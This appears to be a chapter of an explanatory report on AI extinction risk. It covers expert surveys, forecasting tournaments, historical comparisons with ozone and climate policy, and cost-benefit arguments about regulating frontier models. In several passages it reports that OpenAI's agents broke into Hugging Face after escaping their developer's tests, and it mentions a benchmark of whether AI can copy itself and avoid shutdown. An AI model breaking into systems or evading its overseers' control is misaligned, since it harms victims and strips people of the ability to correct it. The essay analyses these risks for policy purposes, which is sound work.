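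Dramatic events other than accidents can also lead to laws. The release of ChatGPT did more than any warning to get general-purpose models into the AI Act.

Governments and OpenAI reacted quickly to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the similar cases that followed. OpenAI paused training and then asked California to strengthen a law the company had once opposed. By the end of November, the White House had obtained its accord and set up a task force, the European Commission had demanded details from two companies, California had sued OpenAI, and leaders from 20 countries had called for human control of frontier models. The bills in Congress also became stronger. In September, under the best-known House proposal, developers would publish safety plans. By December, all three serious bills would let the government block a model.

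All of these reactions relied on an existing power, a promise or a draft. By early December, no legislature described here had passed a new frontier AI law in response. In mid-September, the Republican senator John Kennedy planned to seek quick passage of a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and was unlikely to pass in the weeks after them.

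The incidents did not make AI a leading election issue either. In late October, voters of both parties still wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran, according to the Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026). Nobody had died in the intrusion at Hugging Face, and people could easily see it as another computer crime, against a company most of them had never heard of. Still, five months is a short time for a legislature, and a law passed as quickly as the one of 1938 would arrive around April 2027.

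### Ozone, gene splicing and climate

Earlier warnings from scientists give some idea of how long governments usually take to act. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans four years later, in 1978. In September 1987, 13 years after the warning, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production worldwide and took effect in 1989.

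Genetic engineers got a government response much sooner. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February to work out precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the appeal. But the guidelines bound only researchers the agency funded. Companies followed them voluntarily, and Congress considered several bills without passing any.

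Governments acted more slowly on climate. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun, and governments set up a scientific panel that year. They agreed on a framework treaty in 1992 and on the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on rich countries' emissions, in December 1997. Kyoto took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

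Judged by timing alone, governments did not respond slowly to AI. The EU's duties applied 26 months after the extinction statement, a shorter gap than the one between Molina and Rowland's paper and the American ban on CFC spray cans. Biden's order, since revoked, also came more quickly than the DNA guidelines. The world has no AI treaty after three and a half years, but it had none on ozone or climate at that stage either.

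The response looks much slower beside the technology. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. The Commission could not enforce the EU's rules until 38 months after the statement, and over that time the requirement would fall by a factor of

3^(38/12) ≈ 32

A capability that took 10^25 operations to train in May 2023, just enough to reach the European threshold, would need about 3 × 10^23, or 32 times fewer, by August 2026. The estimate is rough, but even a much slower decline would be a problem that ozone negotiators did not face, because CFCs did not become much easier to make while governments negotiated.

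The comparison also depends heavily on the starting year. Scientists advising President Johnson described the danger of carbon dioxide in 1965, the same year that I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion. Measuring from that year would add more than two decades to the climate delay and nearly six decades to the AI delay. Starting in 2023 also makes the EU look fast, because it had proposed its law two years earlier. In addition, all three of the older warnings led to rules of some kind. A fair sample would include warnings that governments ignored and warnings that turned out to be wrong.

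The older problems were also easier to act on. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes to sell instead. AI developers have no harmless substitute for customers who want the most capable model. The biologists who called for a halt in 1974 were asking it of themselves and of colleagues who shared a funder, at a time when little money was at stake. The 2023 pause letter was mostly addressed to people who had not signed it, at companies already competing for customers.

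Delay also does more harm in some cases than in others. CFCs did their damage gradually, and the ozone layer is now recovering even though the treaty took 13 years. The same delay for AI would last until 2036, and Bengio and colleagues consider a dramatic acceleration plausible before 2030.

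## How much weight the warnings can bear

Officials could check the warning about CFCs by measuring the ozone layer, but they cannot measure whether a future technology will end humanity. They therefore also have to judge the people who say it might, by considering how many of them agree, how well they forecast, and what they gain by raising the alarm.

Open letters are a poor measure of agreement, because people who aren't worried have no reason to sign. Audiences at talks on AI risk are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity was about 50%. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. AI had improved in the meantime and the wording differed slightly,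 but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

### The survey of 2,778 researchers

The 5% figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues first published in January 2024. In October 2023 they contacted people with recent papers at six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The researchers paid participants and told them little about the content beforehand, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions.

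Every respondent was asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, which is higher because a minority gave very large figures. Sixty-eight percent of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave the worst outcome at least 5%.

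Each participant also answered one of three more direct questions.

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |

The question about extinction through loss of control drew higher answers than the first question, though it should have drawn lower ones, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. When Grace and colleagues asked how soon machines would reach a 50% probability, the combined answer was 17 years. When they named the years and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years. They also cite a study in which the public's estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million, depending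 on how the researchers asked. A median of 5% should therefore be read as "small, but too large to ignore" rather than as a measurement.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction questions and the survey's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI. The survey's funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to that movement. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defends its methods in its *FAQ*, partly by noting that a larger rival survey had a response rate of only 4%.

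Only about 10% of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Campaigners therefore probably did not dominate the sample, but most answers came from people who had not studied the question. Those who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, perhaps because the arguments are good or because worried people spend more time on them. Of those asked, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

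### Specialists against superforecasters

A specialist's estimate is more convincing if skilled outsiders agree with it, and in this case they did not. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, mostly about world affairs. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about one-eighth as high.

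The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls in spring 2023 between 11 worried specialists and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so neither group represents its profession. Over the project, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

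Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain this result. They also largely agreed that AI would become powerful, and both put the chance that it would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. They differed over what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

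The two groups differed much less over a thousand years. The worried group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Sceptics who gave 0.12% for this century therefore still saw a substantial risk in the long run.

The sceptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. One of the best tests the two groups found was whether, by 2030, an organisation such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of the same general kind, although the agents did not withstand a shutdown. Even a clear result on the 2030 test would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average.

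### Who has predicted AI better

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The most striking result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

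Both groups underestimated AI, and the people who were less worried about extinction underestimated it more. This does not show that the worried group is right about extinction. Over all 38 questions with known answers, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate individuals held views on extinction that were not noticeably different from everyone else's. Good short-term forecasters may also be no better than others at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

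### The surveys and panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. According to its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the first forecasts were for much less progress than laboratory leaders were predicting. The panel gave AI a 60% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and AI had helped to solve one by December 2026.

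The panel is still having trouble keeping up with AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society since 2025 by about twice as much as experts had, which halved the gap between the two groups.

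In May and June 2026, just before the summer's incidents, the panel estimated the risk of disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The experts thus think much of the danger depends on the speed of progress, which forecasters have been getting wrong. For a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%.

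Some newer results sound more alarming than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changed. The study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

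Opinion on the pace of development may have shifted too. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the figures don't show how many people changed their minds.

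The evidence shows that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, although most of them in 2023 expected AI to do more good than harm. It does not give governments a reliable probability of extinction.

### Estimates by well-known individuals

People who warn in public tend to give higher risk estimates than the typical researcher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several of these during the September 2026 debate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his estimate "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

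| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | About 20% | A catastrophe |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | A catastrophe |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
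| Yann LeCun, in 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity |

Others avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These seven opinions are not independent. Hinton has said that his own reasoning puts the risk above 50%, and that he gives a lower figure because other experts disagree with him. That is a sensible way to form a belief, but averaging the published estimates then counts some people's views more than once.

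### Building AI and forecasting its effects

An engineer who designs car engines knows a great deal about cars, but she may be no better than anyone else at predicting suburbs. Extinction is likewise only partly a question about computers. Suppose, for illustration, that it requires AI to become far more capable than people (80% likely), to pursue harmful goals if it does (30%), to have some workable way of killing everyone (30%), and to meet no adequate response from society (50%). The result is

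0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4%

Someone who put the same steps at 90%, 50%, 50% and 80% would get 18%. AI researchers have special knowledge of the first step and some knowledge of the second. The third needs biologists and military specialists, and the fourth needs people who study governments. (The sum also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse.)

Grace and colleagues concede most of this. They write that their participants were "AI experts, not forecasting experts", and that specialists in many fields have forecast poorly, but they argue that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to make an informed guess. The tournament gives that argument some support, because trained forecasters, the obvious alternative, did worse than the AI experts on questions about AI, though neither group has a track record of predicting extinctions.

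This argument about expertise applies as much to LeCun's confident assurance that AI won't kill everyone as to Hinton's warning that it may, since both men's expertise is in building AI.

### The sceptics' reasons

LeCun doubts that machines will want to preserve themselves, and he thinks the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, not from intelligence. He has long argued that language models learn so little about the physical world from text that a house cat understands it better, and that making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines.

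Recent events have weakened his argument about capability, since a system can break into a computer or prove a theorem without a cat's understanding of its physical surroundings. His point about motives is largely unaffected, because nobody has shown that OpenAI's agents wanted to survive, but the agents did harm without any such wish. The comparison with jet engines depends on engineers noticing faults while they are still small, but OpenAI reportedly learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, days later.

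Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that extinction probabilities should guide policy. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argued that a forecaster needs either similar past events to count or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for extinction from AI. The effects of wording in the 2023 survey support their argument. But an estimate close to zero is just as unreliable as one of 20%.

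*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because people had to rebuild factories and adjust their habits to use it. The essay distinguishes what a system can do from the power people give it, and argues that ordinary precautions, such as limited access and monitoring, should keep even very capable systems under control. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this view, since neglect of basic cybersecurity may explain it. But it also exposes a gap in the argument, because slow adoption by businesses does not protect against a model that escapes from its developer's own tests.

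Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three Montreal academics and a Google vice-president, argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence should want to keep people alive, because AI depends on them for electricity, chips, mines and repairs. In their view, only a fully automated economy would change that, and building one would take a long time and give people many "natural checkpoints" at which to intervene. They accepted that extinction is possible, but compared making its prevention a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God, because an infinite loss matters however unlikely it is.

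AI's dependence on people is still a good reason to doubt a sudden extermination. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a person could use AI to make a pathogen, or that a system could plan badly and destroy what it needs. The checkpoints help only if someone is watching and has the authority to act. Pascal's wager was meant to work however small the probability, and few people would call it Pascal's wager to refuse to board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. Whether the comparison is fair therefore depends on the size of the risk, which the two sides disagree about.

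### Whether executives warn for profit

Another reason to discount the warnings is that some of the people giving them sell AI. Saying that their product may be powerful enough to end the world also advertises its power, and frightened legislators might pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Axios reports that people accused Anthropic of "fear marketing" when Hubinger gave his estimate a few weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, a message that a company trying to attract cautious investors would be unlikely to choose.

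OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, but it also lobbied in Brussels to limit the rules on its models and opposed SB 1047, which would have spared small companies. If it had wanted to use fear to burden its smaller rivals, it would have pressed harder for its own licensing proposal. It looks more like a company that supports regulation in general while resisting specific rules. That is a good reason to distrust its policy advice, but it doesn't show that its leaders invented the danger.

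Anthropic is harder to classify. It gave SB 1047 qualified support and funds a political network that wants stronger safeguards, against the wishes of much of its industry. But strict rules might also benefit Anthropic, because it already spends heavily on safety and its competitors would have to do more to comply.

Sceptics can have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta when he made his best-known arguments, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas works for Google. Most of the people surveyed in 2023 were not executives with a product to promote, and their median estimate was still 5%.

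### Warnings that cost something

A warning is better evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would be unlikely to give it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes in the danger. If 80% of believers would warn the public, and 60% of non-believers would do so because it is good for business, a warning raises that chance only to 57%. Now suppose that 5% of believers would resign over the danger, and 0.5% of non-believers would resign and falsely cite it. A resignation would then raise the chance from 50% to 91%.

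Hinton gave up his position at Google in 2023 and has no AI company to promote. He was 75 and near the end of his career, so he had less to lose by leaving than a younger researcher would have. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Resigning can bring attention, and Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, but few researchers could count on that. The resignations are strong evidence that these people believed what they said, but they don't show whether the warnings were right.

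Anthropic's own conduct that November is more ambiguous. On the 19th it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. Eleven days later Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, so that it could improve security and its control over the model's behaviour. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

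A company that only wanted to sell shares had no need to announce a delay once the sale was over. Delaying puts a company at a disadvantage when rivals are still training, and no law required it. But the announcement would have been braver before the sale, when it might have lowered the share price. Investors do not seem to have minded much, since Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

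## Should governments act before the danger is demonstrated?

Nobody can prove in advance that AI will end humanity, but governments can wait for weaker evidence, such as a model that people try and fail to shut down, or an epidemic started with a chatbot's help. Surveys and forecasts don't provide a reliable probability in the meantime, so governments have to decide how much of this evidence to require before they restrict developers.

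### The case for acting early

The usual argument for acting early starts from the fact that extinction is irreversible. A government that regulates a technology that turns out to be harmless can repeal the rules, having lost some years of progress, but no one can undo a failure to regulate a lethal one. It therefore makes sense to risk the mistake that people can correct. The UN climate treaty of 1992 contains a well-known version of this precautionary principle, under which states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

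Delay can also do irreversible harm to some people. A patient who dies in 2030 of a disease that AI could have helped to cure in 2029 gains nothing if the government repeals its rules in 2031. The principle also gives governments no way to choose between threats. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* that an alien invasion might be as irreversible as a hostile superintelligence, yet governments spend little time on it. Irreversibility is a reason to take a plausible risk more seriously, but someone still has to show that the risk is plausible.

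Legislation is also slow. The EU could not enforce its rules on frontier models until 38 months after the extinction statement, although the bill already existed when the statement appeared. For a law to be in force when a dangerous model arrives, legislators must start work on it years earlier, before anyone can demonstrate the danger. Opponents of early legislation can answer that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to get two models taken offline within hours. But the legal basis was doubtful, and the law covered only access by foreigners. A government that wants a sound emergency power has to pass it before the emergency, so the example is a better argument for a short early law than for no law.

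David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave another reason in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, officials could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it. Health experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, for example, but the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, after engines and refineries had been designed around it for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise warned that early choices about a technology can have effects that are hard to undo.

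This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, also gives opponents of early action an argument, because officials who act early may control the wrong thing. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that favours rules with an expiry date and thresholds that officials can change.

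### The case for waiting

Early rules can turn mistaken guesses into law. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a law that treats insurance as a "high-risk" field, although an insurer might use AI to decide claims or just to read scanned letters. Another law might classify decisions only as automated or not automated. A company that invented a better way for people to supervise a machine would then face the same paperwork as a company with no supervision. A compute threshold is also a guess about which models will turn out to be dangerous.

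Legislators can reduce this problem by making rules easy to amend, as the EU did with its threshold. Some early rules also help a technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of heavy regulation, cite a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid and the 2016 federal drone rules, after which registrations rose quickly. They reject the idea that governments must choose between regulation and innovation.

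A more serious drawback is that delaying AI postpones benefits that save lives. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who saw "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk because regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. The economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that a society might reasonably accept quite a large risk of extinction if AI reduces mortality. As a crude example, suppose a woman of 40 expects to live another 40 years, or another 80 if AI cures the diseases of old age. If she cares only about her own expected lifespan, she should accept any risk of extinction below 50%, since a 50% chance of 80 more years is worth the same to her as 40 years for certain.

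That sum compares building AI now with never building it, whereas most proposed rules would only delay it. A 40-year-old American has roughly a 0.5% chance of dying within two years, so a two-year delay is worthwhile for her if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. For an 85-year-old, whose chance of dying in that time is about one in six, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than about 17 percentage points. People who reason only from self-interest could therefore disagree about a delay even if they agreed about the risk.

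Rules can also favour large firms. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that this could endanger safety as well as competition. If most products rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Researchers outside those firms would also lose the close access to leading models that safety work needs. Supporters of regulation reply, as in the dispute over licensing, that the cost of computing already keeps most firms out.

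Finally, developers might move abroad to avoid regulation. A law that applies to every model sold in a country gives them little reason to, because they would still have to comply to sell there. The risk is greater with rules on training, which a company can escape by building its data centres abroad.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Governments often compare costs and benefits by putting a price on small risks of death. US agencies use about $10 million per life. If 100,000 workers each want an extra $100 to accept a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they want $10 million to accept a risk that will kill, on average, one of them.

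Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and that a set of rules would cut this chance by a tenth, to 0.9%. For 340 million Americans the gain is

0.01 × 0.1 × 340 million × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

or about 12% of what the United States produces in a year. If the chance was only 0.01% to begin with, the same rules are worth $34 billion. The middle row of the table uses the estimate for this century that sceptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

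| Risk without the rules | Value of removing a tenth of it | Value per American |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.4 trillion | $10,000 |
| 0.12% | $408 billion | $1,200 |
| 0.01% | $34 billion | $100 |

The calculation understates the harm because it leaves out people outside the United States, who are 96% of humanity, everyone not yet born, and smaller disasters that the same rules might prevent. But it also omits the cost of the rules and the benefits they might delay. If AI would otherwise prevent 1% of the roughly three million deaths in the United States each year, a year's delay would mean 30,000 more deaths, a loss valued at $300 billion. The rules would still be worth having at a 1% risk of extinction if they delayed those benefits by 11 years, but at a 0.01% risk a delay of six weeks would cancel the gain.

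The price of $10 million comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, and it may not apply to an event in which everyone dies. The reduction of a tenth is also invented. No one has measured how much any rule lowers the risk of extinction, and a bad rule could raise it.

Despite these gaps, the method can be used in reverse to find how high the risk must be for rules to be worth their cost. If the rules cost $50 billion, they are worth it when the original risk is above about 0.015%, or one in 7,000, well below the sceptics' 0.12%. A government would not need to know whether the true figure was 1% or 10%. But if the rules removed only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to about 1.5%. Much of the argument about cheap rules should therefore be about whether they work.

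### Jones's estimates

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turned this reasoning into a model. By the official value of a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. But safety spending will remove only part of the danger. In his main case, Jones assumed that a 1% risk arrives after ten years, that half of it cannot be removed, and that spending a whole year's national income would eliminate half of the rest.

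To test whether any spending is worthwhile, Jones estimates how much safety the first dollar would buy. In ten years' time, the remaining life of an average American will be worth about 120 years of income at today's values. The removable risk is 0.5%, so removing it is worth 0.6 of a year's income. Each year's income spent removes half of that risk, and multiplying one half by the ten years of spending gives an effectiveness of 5. Multiplying 5 by 0.6 gives 3, so the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety, and later dollars buy less. He found that the best level of spending was 15.8% of national income a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

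If the risk is 0.1% instead, the first dollar buys only 30 cents' worth of safety, and the right amount to spend is nothing. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. These results exclude future generations. When Jones included one future generation as large as the present one, the best level in his main case rose from 15.8% to 29.5%.

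Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a much greater danger. In one version of their model, people would give up at least 70% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

Jones compares his results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He adds that few people think this was the ideal amount. The comparison makes large sums seem less strange, but governments knew what they would get from lockdowns. Nobody knows how to spend 15.8% of American output, about $4.6 trillion a year, on making AI safe, or has data on how much risk the money would remove. His model supports the more modest conclusion that present spending is far too low if the risk is near 1% and money can reduce it.

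### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying a probability by a harm becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the harm has no limit. Suppose somebody claims that the future could contain 10^16 people, and that a new regulation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all. By this arithmetic the regulation saves 10,000 lives on average, so it would justify spending $100 billion. An opponent could claim that the regulation has a two-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an invention that would have saved humanity. Nobody could show which of them was right, so the policy would depend on who imagined the larger number.

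Track records don't help much in judging forecasts of such small chances. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure which forecaster is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the chances of rare disasters for a lifetime without anyone noticing. They conclude that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of probabilities it cannot justify to those who reasonably reject them.

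The objection defeats arguments that depend on one-in-a-trillion chances, but Jones reaches large numbers without relying on such chances or counting the unborn. Most estimates in the public debate are between 0.1% and 25%. These may be wrong, but people routinely insure themselves against risks of that size. Inaction also raises the problem of consent, because a company that builds something that might kill everyone imposes a risk that people could reasonably reject.

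Some lawyers try to avoid the calculation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that Cass Sunstein, a prominent defender of cost-benefit analysis, asks only that regulators facing a possible catastrophe choose the least costly means to their ends. A town that follows this advice first decides to fence a cliff, then looks for the cheapest fence that works. But the town still faces the same difficulty when it decides which cliffs need a fence.

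### The dispute over evidence-based policy

On 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Arvind Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a law passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also asked for more transparency, better warning systems, and a blueprint matching possible findings to policies.

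Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, and an unprecedented disaster provides no evidence before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

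Casper and colleagues also compared the call for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' long campaigns of delay. They complained that five of the seventeen signatories had industry affiliations that the statement did not disclose. A note added in October of that year acknowledged unlisted affiliations but did not specify them. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The comparison is also less exact than it looks. By the mid-1960s doctors had strong evidence that smoking was killing people, so the tobacco companies were denying a demonstrated harm, whereas nobody has demonstrated that AI would cause extinction.

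Casper and colleagues strengthen this reply by dividing regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by restricting the release of a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model or record their tests. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. If a process rule applies to the wrong company, the main harm is some extra paperwork.

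Companies will not always produce that evidence unprompted, because a written warning can be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that cautions firms about engineers who email about possible faults. If companies had to record dangers and show the record to officials, they would no longer gain an advantage by not looking for them.

Their list of fifteen measures includes independent risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection and written shutdown procedures. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, China three, and Britain and the United States one each. California and New York have since adopted some of the others.

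By then the two camps' positions were close. The California report, whose lead writers included Rishi Bommasani from the 2024 statement, accepted prediction and modelling as evidence, as well as harms that had already happened. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that the blueprint in the 2024 statement resembled if-then commitments, which the *Science* paper had requested. Together these ideas make a middle course in which governments require evidence now and agree in advance which findings would bring in stricter limits.

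SB 53 follows only the first half of the middle course, because no finding triggers a power to stop a model. Any stronger response therefore depends on legislators acting once the evidence arrives. The break-in at Hugging Face tested this, and by early December neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law on frontier AI in response. Process rules also cannot help if a catastrophe is the first clear sign of danger, so the middle course suits people who expect smaller accidents first.

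### The lead over China

In American politics, the most common argument against regulating AI is that China would take the lead. The best version of this argument accepts the danger but assumes that very powerful AI is coming whatever any one country does. On that assumption, it matters who builds it first, and a democracy with a free press and independent courts is more likely to use it well than an authoritarian state. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, goes further, arguing that because AI is so unlike earlier technologies, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their means of attack.

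The concern about losing the American lead over China counts against a particular rule only if the rule slows American developers enough to matter. If engineers keep working on the next model during testing, a month of testing before every release shortens a six-month lead to five months, but the lead does not shrink further with each release. A rule that made all research 10% slower would eliminate the six-month lead in five years if Chinese progress continued at its old speed. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might slow down somewhat too. Some rules protect the lead, because a developer that has to guard its weights against theft is less likely to lose a finished model to its rivals.

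The argument also depends on China racing regardless. So far China has set no limit on training. In *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, Scribner (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever slows down alone falls behind. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently agree, since in July 2026 they supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability.

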